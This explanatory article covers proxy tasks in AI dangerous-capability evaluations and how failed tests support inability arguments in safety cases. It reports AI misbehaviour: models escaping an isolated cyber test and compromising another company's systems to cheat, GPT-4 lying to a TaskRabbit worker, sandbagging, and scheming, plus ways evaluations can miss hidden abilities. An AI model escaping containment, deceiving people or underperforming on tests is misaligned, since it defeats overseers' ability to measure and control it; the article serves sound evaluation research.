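# Proxy task validity: when failing a test shows that a dangerous task is out of reach

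## What a proxy task is and why evaluators use one

In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), a proxy task is a safe task that evaluators give a system to judge whether it could carry out a harmful one. The harmful task, such as attacking a power grid or developing a biological weapon, is called the dangerous task. Developers and governments want to know before a model's release whether it could do such things or help someone else do them, but they cannot find out by letting it try, so evaluators use a proxy task instead. When the model fails, they commonly conclude that it cannot do the dangerous task either. This conclusion rests on an assumption called proxy task validity, which is that a system that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task.

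*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes, with three examples, how evaluators can test for a catastrophic risk. They start with an unacceptable outcome, work out a strategy an AI system or its user could use to cause it, and then design a task that tracks whether the system could carry out that strategy.

| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use the system to develop a biological weapon | A terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject correctly |
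| The system acquires destructive power on its own | It earns money and copies itself across the internet until it has large financial resources | Set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs |
| The system steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a more powerful, misaligned system | It gains access to the developer's servers through the network | Identify weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information |

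The entries in the second column differ considerably from those in the third. Opening an account on a job site is only a minor early step toward surviving on the internet without human help, and answering questions about a weapon is different from doing laboratory work. Evaluators accept this difference because it makes the test safe.

Even a proxy task can do harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts an incident OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The explainer's author concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce settings such as classified networks or advanced laboratories,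 and that after such containment failures they should not. Evaluators who follow this advice will run safer tests that resemble the dangerous task less, so their choice of proxy will matter more.

The word "proxy" covers two different relations, correlation and necessity. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe proxy tasks as concrete tasks on which performance correlates with performance on a high-level capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how far AI helps people do harm, takes a similar statistical view. It recommends that researchers first check that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of strong prediction. An R² of 0.25 means that the proxy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the results it is supposed to predict, which may be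 enough to compare models. Ruling out a capability requires a stricter relation, in which success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task.

### An example: flaws in the software of critical infrastructure

Goemans and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to find flaws in the software of critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply, and asks an AI model for help. The person has some technical training, as a data analyst or an engineer would, but little or no knowledge of security, and can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks. This description is a risk model (many authors say "threat model"), which specifies who or what causes the harm, by what means and to what target.

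The analyst could search the internet and use existing tools without the model. Evaluators therefore look for uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task compared with the tools that person already has. Goemans and colleagues count uplift only when the model raises the analyst to a higher tier of attacker. The lowest such tier is an apprentice with one to three years of professional security experience. This measure is arguably coarse, because a model that let the analyst attack more targets at the same skill level would not count. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list larger and more frequent attacks as a topic for further research.

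Evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises as the proxy. These are security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string, the "flag". Grading is easy because the solver either has the flag or does not. One exercise might ask which file in a program contains a flaw, and a harder one might ask for the faulty code itself. Evaluators can let the model attempt the exercises alone, or give volunteers the model and measure how much better they do. To interpret the scores, evaluators also need to know how analysts and apprentices perform with only internet search. If the analyst still performs below the apprentice's level with the model's help, evaluators count this as evidence that the analyst could not use the model to find flaws in real infrastructure.

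A developer who wants to release the model can use that result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. Regulators and companies in nuclear energy, aviation and the railways have long used safety cases. A failed test supports an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even with all safeguards removed. Clymer and colleagues include the case where the system runs on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power.

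A refusal therefore does not count as a failure. A model that declines to solve a security puzzle may still be able to solve it. For this reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separately measures what a model knows, how well it resists misuse and how harmful its answers are. None of these scores determines the others. To argue that a model is unable to do a task, evaluators need evidence about what it knows, which a high refusal rate does not provide.

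### The workflow and its unstated step

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, examined the safety plans of the major developers and found a common procedure behind them. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe it, the evaluation of an existing model has four steps:

1. Evaluators assess the threat vectors, meaning the ways in which the system could cause harm. In the infrastructure example, they write down the analyst, the search for flaws and the target.
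2. They design proxy tasks that estimate the system's ability to exploit those threat vectors, here the capture-the-flag exercises.
3. They try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. This effort is elicitation, and it can involve careful prompting, tools, extra computation or further training.
4. If the model can do the tasks, the developer acts, for example by withholding the model or by stopping its training until the risk is resolved.

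The list does not cover a model that fails the proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers implicitly assume that if evaluators cannot make a model perform well on these tasks, it is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities and is therefore safe to deploy. In practice this assumption is a fifth step, and every release that follows a failed test depends on it.

Concluding that a model is safe because it failed a test takes more justification than acting on a success. A model that solves the exercises has demonstrated a skill, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call a lower bound on its capabilities. Failure does not set an upper bound, because the same model may succeed once someone gives it better tools or trains it further. Success can also mislead, since solving puzzles is quite different from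 compromising a water company, but that mistake causes an unnecessary delay, while misreading a failure may put a dangerous model into public use.

### Three assumptions behind a failed test

When evaluators test an existing model, the fifth step depends on three assumptions: proxy task validity, comprehensive threat modelling and adequate elicitation. All three can fail in the infrastructure example, each in a different way.

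Comprehensive threat modelling means that evaluators have considered every relevant way the system could cause harm. Suppose they test whether the model helps the analyst find software flaws, but overlook that it could also help the analyst trick an employee into handing over a password. Even if the capture-the-flag results are accurate, the evaluators have no results for the route to harm they missed.

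The assumption of proxy task validity can be wrong even when the evaluators have the right risk model and the AI model really does fail the exercises. It is wrong if the AI model can help the analyst find flaws in real infrastructure by a method the exercises don't require. The evaluators have then measured a skill correctly, but the analyst did not need the AI model to have it. Barnett and Thiergart frame the requirement in terms of necessity, and say that an unanticipated alternative path to the dangerous task would defeat it.

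Without adequate elicitation, a model can fail a test of the right skill even though it has that skill, because the evaluators did not bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. In CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws in one category. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator who had stopped at the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model could not exploit most of these flaws.

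A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluation organisation METR, told 80,000 Hours that a weak model would get the same test result as a capable one that recognised the test and chose to do a mediocre job. She did not think this very likely for the model under discussion, but she worried that the score could not be used to tell the two cases apart.

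Each problem also has a different remedy. Evaluators fix incomplete threat modelling by adding a risk model to their list, an invalid proxy by changing the task, and weak elicitation by trying harder to get good performance on the existing task. If capture-the-flag exercises measure a skill that the dangerous task does not require, running them a thousand more times with the best available tools will not make them a valid proxy.

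The line between threat modelling and proxy validity is less sharp than the definitions suggest. If evaluators overlook a method of finding flaws, the oversight is a gap in the threat model when they list methods one by one, but a fault in the proxy when they list only "finding flaws in infrastructure software". The safety argument depends on someone checking for it under either heading. Barnett and Thiergart consider all three assumptions easier to justify for misuse by people than for systems that act on their own.

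### From the first autonomy tests to the developers' frameworks

Evaluators reasoned this way before they had the term "proxy task". Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The dangerous task was autonomous replication. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for access to a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. ARC tried out parts of this task, such as installing a freely available language model on a new server, drawing up a workable overall plan and hiring people for small jobs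 through the website TaskRabbit.

ARC found the model ineffective, and OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. But ARC had not been able to train the model further for the tasks and had not tested the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote in the same passage that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reach a reliable judgement, so the adequacy of elicitation was in doubt from the start. ARC published its own account, METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), on 17 March.

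In one task that became famous, GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring someone, correcting popular versions of the story in which the model devised the plan by itself. Still, the model got past the puzzle without solving it itself.

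In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made a general proposal for this kind of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They distinguished evaluations of what a model can do from evaluations of what it is inclined to do, and listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation. They argued that evaluation results should inform decisions about training, deployment and security.

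Developers soon wrote such tests into their own rules. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These plans also covered future models. Evaluators would test for precursor capabilities, which they expected to appear before the dangerous ones, and the developer would stop or add precautions once a model displayed them. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents explicitly discussed a safety buffer between the precursor and the dangerous capability, while OpenAI's relied on one implicitly. A proxy for a precursor is valid only if the proxy is necessary for the precursor and the precursor is necessary for the dangerous capability.

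OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) illustrates how developers reported failure in this period. GPT-4o scored 0% on autonomous replication and adaptation tasks across 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps, and OpenAI concluded that the model "was unable to robustly take autonomous actions." On OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, the model scored 95% when given 100 attempts at each problem. The 0% score is good evidence about the replication and adaptation tasks as OpenAI ran them, but concluding from it that GPT-4o could not replicate in the real world requires all three assumptions.

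Researchers began to write the assumptions down in 2024. In March, Clymer and colleagues made one a standard part of an inability argument, namely that a system that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the harmful strategies either. In November, Barnett and Thiergart named this condition "proxy task validity" and argued that regulators should require developers to state and justify it.

The practice continues, and METR published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. But there is still little published evidence on the original question of autonomous replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compares two studies with opposing results, both from 2025 and so older than the 2026 models. Black and colleagues tested many separate subtasks and found that models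 fell short of the necessary level, while Pan and colleagues tested fewer but more integrated scenarios and reported positive results. The review rates the overall evidence as speculative and finds a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints.

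## When failing the proxy rules out the dangerous task

To rule out a dangerous task is to show that a system lacks the ability to do it, with enough confidence to act on. A failed test can do this through a short deductive argument. Let D be the dangerous task and P the proxy task:

1. If a system can do D, it can do P.
2. This system cannot do P.
3. So this system cannot do D.

This argument form, called modus tollens, is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Premise 1 restates proxy task validity, since "a system that fails P cannot do D" and "a system that can do D can do P" are logically equivalent. The wording in the list is easier to check, because a single system that could do D but not P would refute it. Evaluators get premise 2 from the test and their elicitation efforts.

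A report that gives only a test score and a conclusion leaves out premise 1. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to a cyber safety case drafted by Goemans and colleagues. It recommends writing out the assumption that makes each step valid, called a warrant. In one hypothetical example, a developer claims that it could take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack, because monitoring, revising the safety case and the emergency protocol together fit into that time. The claim follows only if these activities come one after another without delay. Once this is written down, a reviewer can ask whether it is true. Premise 1 is the warrant for the conclusion drawn from a failed proxy test, and a reviewer can question it in the same way.

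Barrett and colleagues also warn that an argument that looks valid can still contain two fallacies, equivocation and circularity. Equivocation means using one word in two senses, and here the risk lies in the word "can". In a test report, "cannot do P" may mean that the model failed within a few attempts with a particular set of tools. In the risk model, "can do D" may mean that an attacker eventually succeeds after any number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will usually fail a test of a few attempts, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Evaluators can safely use Premise 1 only if they hold both tasks to the same standard.

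Evaluators might argue that P is necessary for D because no past model that failed P could do D. This argument is circular if they classed those models as unable to do D because they had failed P. They would already be assuming that P is necessary, so the track record would be no evidence for it.

The logic is simple, but its premises are hard to establish. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and some developers have warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their own models.

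### Necessity, sufficiency and correlation

Premise 1 makes success at P a necessary condition for success at D, as Barnett and Thiergart require. Success at some tasks is sufficient for success at D but not necessary. Suppose D is finding flaws in infrastructure software, and evaluators ask a model to find one particular, very well hidden flaw in a water company's systems. A model that finds it has done D, but a model that fails may still be capable of D, because the same software may contain many flaws that are easier to find. Failing a realistic, difficult task of this kind is therefore weak evidence of safety, even though the task looks like a serious test and success at it would be alarming.

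Correlation is different again. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 can do D, and evaluators compare two proxies. The numbers are invented:

| | Can do D, pass | Can do D, fail | Cannot do D, pass | Cannot do D, fail | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 90 | 0.68 |
| Proxy B | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0.05 |

Proxy A predicts the dangerous ability well, with an R² far above the 0.25 that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives as an example of strong prediction. Yet a developer who released every model that failed proxy A would release three of the ten dangerous ones. Proxy B predicts poorly because two-thirds of the harmless models pass it. But no dangerous model fails proxy B, so it rules out D for the 30 models that fail.

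Evaluators cannot draw up such a table for a real dangerous task, because they cannot let models attempt it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a partial remedy, an index of task similarity, which would show how much a dangerous task differs from the tasks on which researchers have checked the proxy. Applying the findings to the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation. Scores on P and D may also be correlated because of a common cause. If larger models are better at everything, both scores will rise with model size even when neither ability depends on the other. A new training method that improves only one of the abilities would then end the correlation without warning.

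Goemans and colleagues use both ideas. They define proxy tasks by correlation, but they call a set of proxies adequate only if failing it implies that the risk model is of no concern. They suggest that proxies can meet this requirement by resembling necessary steps in the risk model or by strongly predicting success at tasks essential to it. Resemblance to a necessary step directly supports premise 1, but prediction supports it only partly, because the link between the proxy and the essential task is still statistical.

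### Four grounds for necessity

Evaluators can defend premise 1 on four main grounds: P is a step in D, an easier version of D, a task that anyone able to do D could do with the same ability, or a measure of a skill that D requires. Each has its own weaknesses.

When P is a step of D, the reasoning is direct. An attacker who wants to enter a water company's network through an undiscovered software flaw must find the flaw, so a model that cannot find flaws cannot carry out this attack alone. The argument fails if D can be done without that step or if someone else can do the step. An attacker could buy information about the flaw and use the model for everything else. A model might also learn the missing skill while it works on D. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models can learn from the material they receive during a task (in-context learning). A model that is partly competent at several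 component skills, or that narrowly fails every component test, might acquire the missing skills this way.

An easier version of D might be an attack on a small simulated network with no defenders. Anyone who can do the hard task should manage the easy one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to GPT-5 and autonomous replication. GPT-5 succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while replication was estimated to require the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. METR has since measured far longer task lengths for newer models, so the comparison reflects the models of 2025. The comparison is also weaker if a project of several weeks can be divided into short tasks that a model can complete and check one at a time, because the project's total length then overstates its difficulty.

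The proxy has to be easier than D for AI systems, and people's experience of what is hard may be a poor guide to that. A simplified task can also lack something that helps in the real one. Evaluators who cut a test network off from the internet remove the defenders, but also public documentation and other people's tools. A system could then fail the supposedly easier version and still be able to do D.

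P need not be part of D if both draw on the same ability. A hacker who can break into a water company could presumably break into a test network built by evaluators, although no attack on the company would require it. Evaluators can therefore build a safe target from scratch. But the ability may be narrow. A model might have learned a great deal about one manufacturer's control software and very little about the system in the test. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far a capability displayed in one context carries over to another. They are discussing predictions from tests to the real world, but the same doubt applies to whether a real-world ability would show up in a test. Human experts usually have the basic skills of their field as well as the advanced ones. This is less certain for AI systems, because their training differs so much from a human education.

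Finally, P may measure a skill that D needs, as a quiz measures knowledge of a subject. For failure on P to rule out D, D must require the skill and anyone with the skill must pass P. The first condition can fail if there is a substitute for the skill. For example, an attacker who can look up the facts does not need a model that remembers them. The second condition fails when P also requires something besides the skill.

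*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The evidence came from tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). The reviewers noted that weak planning or poor tool use could also explain some of the failures.

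These grounds give different degrees of certainty. A step that every way of doing D includes is logically necessary. Arguments from an easier version, a redirected ability or a measured skill depend on generalisations about how abilities go together, and an unusual system may be an exception.

### When there is more than one path

Most dangerous tasks can be done in several ways, and a step on one path may be absent from another. Suppose D is helping an attacker shut down a water company's pumps, and evaluators have identified two paths:

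- On the software path, the model finds a flaw in the company's remote-access system, uses it to enter the network and takes over the pump controls.
- On the password path, the model writes a message that persuades an employee to give up a password, logs in and takes over the pump controls.

The evaluators test the model and establish that it cannot find flaws, which rules out the software path. The password path does not require finding a flaw, so the model may still be able to do D. The evaluators could now test whether the model can write a message persuasive enough to deceive an employee. If it cannot, it fails at least one step on each path. Alternatively, they could test whether it can take over pump controls, which both paths require. A failure there would rule out both paths, however good the model is at finding flaws or deceiving employees.

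Failing a step rules out only the paths that contain it. To rule out the dangerous task, evaluators need a failed step on every path, or one failed step that all paths share. The attacker must also need the model for that step. If the attacker has an accomplice who knows the pump controls, the model's failure to operate them doesn't rule out the task.

Testing a shared step can cover paths nobody has listed. Any attack that stops the pumps through the network has to send them a command, so the evaluators can argue from the design of the equipment without imagining every way into the network. But this argument assumes that the attack goes through the network. If the attacker could persuade a worker to switch off the pumps by hand, the software, password and control tests would all be irrelevant.

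Clymer and colleagues address this limit by narrowing the claim. In their standard inability argument, failing the proxies shows only that the system cannot execute the strategies identified by a red team, a group assigned to think like an attacker. The developer must separately argue that the red team is good enough at thinking of strategies compared with users and the AI system itself. Premise 1 then applies to a known list of strategies, and others can challenge the claim that the list is complete.

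The rule also shows that the template by Goemans and colleagues is ambiguous. It has one suite of exercises for discovering flaws and another for exploiting them. They call the proxies adequate if the system's failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern, which could mean failing one suite or failing both. If the model must both discover and exploit a flaw to carry out the attack, failing one suite is enough to rule it out. If an attacker could look up a known flaw and use the model only to exploit it, failing the discovery suite doesn't rule out the attack.

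This matters because real attacks vary. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined over 12,000 real-world attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drew up seven typical attack chains. One is denial of service, in which attackers overwhelm a service with traffic without needing to find a flaw in its software.

The Google DeepMind team then used breach records and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks in each chain, the stages that demand the most time, effort or knowledge. They selected tests for those stages, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 1 of the 12 hardest. Defenders can use this method to see where a model might make attacks easier. But a stage can be a bottleneck without being a necessary step in the sense of premise 1. An attacker with enough money or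 patience may get through it without the model's help, or choose a chain that avoids it.

Google DeepMind's argument about scheming also depends on shared steps. In the company's view, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, so showing that the model lacks one of them should be enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model with only one of these abilities could still cause severe harm, citing past accidents in which a single faulty change caused great damage without skilful concealment. They recommend showing that the model lacks both. The accidents weaken the assumption that ordinary oversight would stop an unskilled saboteur, but they do not show that a scheming model could do without stealth, since nobody was trying to hide anything.

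### Putting numbers on a failed test

Evaluators will rarely be certain of premise 1. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true once the developer has supported it, and leave probabilities to future research. A small calculation shows how much this uncertainty can matter.

Let b be the chance that a system able to do D does not need P's skill, and let m be the chance that a system which has the skill still fails the test. Assume, to be cautious, that the systems that do not need the skill also lack it, so that they all fail. A system able to do D can then fail in two ways. With probability b it does D by another path and lacks the skill. With probability 1 − b it has the skill, and it then fails by mischance, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance with probability m. Writing Pr for probability, this gives:

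Pr(fail | D) = b + (1 − b)m

Here D means that the system can do the dangerous task. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a system can do D after it has failed:

Pr(D | fail) = Pr(fail | D) × Pr(D) ÷ [Pr(fail | D) × Pr(D) + Pr(fail | not D) × Pr(not D)]

Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that the system can do D, and that 80% of harmless systems fail the test. Of 10,000 such systems, 1,000 can do D and 9,000 cannot, and 7,200 of the harmless ones fail. If b is 0 and m is 0.02, only 20 of the dangerous systems fail, or about 0.3% of all 7,220 failures. The table compares this with two cases in which P is not always necessary, and adds a column for a system that starts with a 50% chance of being able to do D. All the numbers are illustrative.

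| b | m | Share of dangerous systems that fail | Chance of D after a failure, starting from 10% | Chance of D after a failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 31.4% | 4.2% | 28.2% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 30% | 4.0% | 27.3% |

When three in ten dangerous systems do not need the skill, a failure reduces the chance of D only from 10% to about 4.2%. Perfect elicitation, with m at 0, would lower that figure only to 4.0%, because 300 of the 1,000 dangerous systems would still fail. A developer in this position gains far more from a better proxy than from better prompts.

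The starting probability also matters. A failed test may be enough for a small model that nobody expected to be dangerous, but far from enough for one that experts already think has an even chance of being able to do D. Looking only at the final figure can therefore mislead. In the case with a 10% starting chance and a 4.2% result, the developer could report nearly 96% confidence that the system cannot do D, although it could have reported 90% before the test. For this reason, Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend looking at how much a piece of evidence changes the probability of a claim. By their simplest measure, the difference between the two probabilities, the test added 5.8 percentage points of confidence. Failing a necessary proxy would have added 9.7.

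Repeating the test helps little when b is the main problem. The 300 dangerous systems that can do without the skill would also fail a second test of it, and the chance of D would stay at about 4%. If the second test instead measures a different skill, with the same values of b and m, and dangerous systems fail the two tests independently, about 99 of the 1,000 would fail both. If the same 7,200 harmless systems fail both, the chance of D falls to about 1.4%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give a general formula for this effect: further evidence for a claim adds most when it was unlikely given the earlier evidence alone but is likely if the claim is true. Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, because a system that does the dangerous task in an unusual way may need neither skill.

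In practice, evaluators cannot reliably set b to 0.30 or any other exact value. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied the reasoning behind Bayes' rule to Google DeepMind's tests, asking whether the failures were more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They declined to publish numbers because the estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged instead that the failures moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do what these tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. When b is large, failures likewise give good evidence about P but much weaker evidence about D.

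Doubt about premise 1 also adds to the other doubts in a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small fragment of a cyber safety case whose seven components all had to hold. They calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect developers would find that level very hard to reach, and a full safety case has many more components. Their figures assume that the components are independent, so using several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

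### How hard the proxy should be

Evaluators can try to lower b by choosing an easier proxy. A system able to attack a water company is more likely to be able to write a short working program than to solve an expert-level security puzzle. But harmless systems can write short programs too, and the test can't rule out the dangerous task for any system that passes.

An easy proxy is better than a hard one for ruling D out, but it clears fewer harmless systems and is worse for raising an alarm. Consider the same imaginary group of 10,000 systems, again with illustrative numbers and perfect elicitation. If 30% of the dangerous systems and 95% of the harmless ones fail a hard proxy, it clears 8,850 systems, of which 300, or 3.4%, can do D. If only 1% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones fail an easy proxy, it clears 910 systems, of which 10, or 1.1%, can do D. The easy proxy therefore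 clears far fewer dangerous systems, but it leaves 8,100 harmless ones without clearance. Passing it is also very weak evidence of danger, raising the chance of D only from 10% to 10.9%, whereas passing the hard proxy raises it to 61%.

Changing the pass mark has a similar effect. A developer who treats 20% on a set of exercises as a warning, instead of 50%, can be more confident that a dangerous system would reach the mark, but will get more false alarms. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because someone may later get more out of the model than the evaluators did. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks at which the model does badly. Evaluators could easily do that by making the tasks harder, and failure would then be weaker evidence that the model can't do D.

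A proxy task can be easy without being necessary for D. Clymer and colleagues suggest opening an account on Mechanical Turk as one proxy for a system surviving on its own. This is easy for a person, but a system that earned its money elsewhere would not need an account. Making a proxy easier helps only if it removes requirements that at least one way of doing D does not have.

Clymer and colleagues recommend testing a series of increasingly difficult tasks, starting with components and simplified versions of the dangerous task. The distance between the hardest task the system can do and the dangerous task is its margin of safety. A wide margin allows for some mistakes about premise 1 and for later improvements in tools. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments based on such tests as potentially strong but poor at scaling to more capable systems, because a system able to automate half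 of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. As models improve, they pass the easy tasks first, so evaluators who want to report a failure have to use harder tasks, which are more difficult to defend as necessary for the dangerous one.

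## What a safety case must show before a failed test counts

A developer who wants to rely on a failed test has to defend more than the choice of proxy. The failure must reflect a real inability, and the inability must last for as long as the model is in use. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out the standard inability argument as six premises:

1. A red team has identified strategies that users or AI systems could follow to cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the systems, for example after the developer had published their weights.
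2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The systems cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have at the proxy tasks.
5. The systems will remain unable to do the proxy tasks during the deployment window, the period the safety case covers, even as they learn or as people modify them.
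6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and with the AI systems themselves.

Premise 2 is proxy task validity. Premises 1 and 6 concern threat modelling, and premises 3 and 4 concern elicitation. Premise 5 is needed because a system can change after its test. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that cannot develop a biological weapon at release but infers the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Users who have a system's weights can also train it for new purposes.

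A developer that keeps the weights secure can go on testing the model and withdraw it if it starts to pass. Publishing the weights makes withdrawal impossible, so the developer then needs a wide margin of safety from the start. Clymer and colleagues apply this reasoning even to GPT-2, an early and weak language model. They think it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but find it difficult to rule out that better scaffolding could one day make it dangerous.

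For premise 3, they prefer supervised fine-tuning. Evaluators do the proxy tasks themselves and train the model on their solutions, although human solutions may teach a method that does not suit the model. Evaluators can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that never happens to succeed gets no reward to learn from.

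### The infrastructure example as a safety case

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a template for cyber risk. They link each claim to its evidence and list defeaters, which are ways the claim could fail. The analyst from the infrastructure example is one of their cases and can illustrate each step, from the risk model to the result.

The developer begins with the risk model, listing combinations of attacker type, method and target, and tests at least the easiest ones. Goemans and colleagues distinguish seven tiers of attacker, from a disgruntled worker without technical skills to a state that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. The analyst belongs to the second tier and the apprentice to the third. As evidence that the list is adequate, the developer can cite risk analyses by recognised outside bodies or have outsiders review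 its own. The template uses this approach only for known types of attack and leaves novel ones to monitoring after release. The defeater here is that governments do not disclose every method of attack, so a list based on public information may miss some. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

Nobody can safely test the claim that the model cannot help the analyst find flaws in real infrastructure, so the developer then replaces it with a claim about capture-the-flag exercises. In the easiest exercises on finding flaws, the model gets a short description of a known flaw and has to locate it in the code. In the hardest, it has to find a complex flaw that nobody has described. The developer must use experiments or expert judgement to show that these exercises strongly indicate what the model could do for the analyst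 in practice.

Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters here. The first is the commercial pressure on the choice of tasks, described earlier. The second is that a total score may not reflect everything the model can do, because skills can interact. A model with modest scores at both finding and exploiting flaws might achieve more by combining the two skills than either score suggests. An outside check of the tasks, or a shared standard for writing them, would help more with the first defeater than with the second.

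#### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from the scores of people who work without the model. Suppose apprentices with only internet search solve 40% of the exercises, and analysts without the model solve 15%. If analysts solve 30% with the model, their score has doubled but is still below the apprentices' score. Under the template's definition of uplift, the developer can still claim that the model does not uplift the analyst.

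The claim depends heavily on the 40% figure. If the evaluators recruited unusually good apprentices, the threshold is too high and the model looks safer than it is. Goemans and colleagues also warn that people in a study may not have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers. A volunteer may give up after an afternoon, while the analyst in the risk model has several weeks. Apprentices who give up early lower the threshold and make the test stricter, but analysts who give up early make the model look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker.

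A result just below the threshold therefore deserves less trust than one far below it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helped to write the template. AISI's accompanying summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, advises less confidence in the argument as scores approach the threshold. The researchers become less sure that the tests represent the real risk, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model is not sandbagging. In the invented example, the developer would have a much stronger case if analysts scored 16% with the model than if they scored 30%.

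#### Running the test and reporting the result

Evaluators next choose how to run the test. They can use the automated tests or volunteer trials described earlier, or let the model work with occasional hints from a person. Goemans and colleagues ask for expert support for this choice but list no specific defeater. One possible defeater is that a trial in which volunteers only chat with the model would not cover an attacker who builds it into an agent, a program that carries out many steps without supervision. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests because such an agent could be more capable than the attacker working through a chat window.

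The final claim is that the model did not score above the apprentice's level. The direct evidence is the score and an independent review to catch errors. The developer must also show that the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues ask for a record of this work and transcripts of individual runs, which outsiders should review. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. If the risk model requires the strictest standard, evaluators should keep revising prompts, tools and training until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement.

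The safety case could still fail in three ways. Attackers may have private scaffolding that is better than the evaluators'. A state may have training data that evaluators lack, such as a private database of software flaws. And a model might hide its ability even during fine-tuning. Conservative thresholds give some protection against the first two problems.

### Attaching a level of confidence

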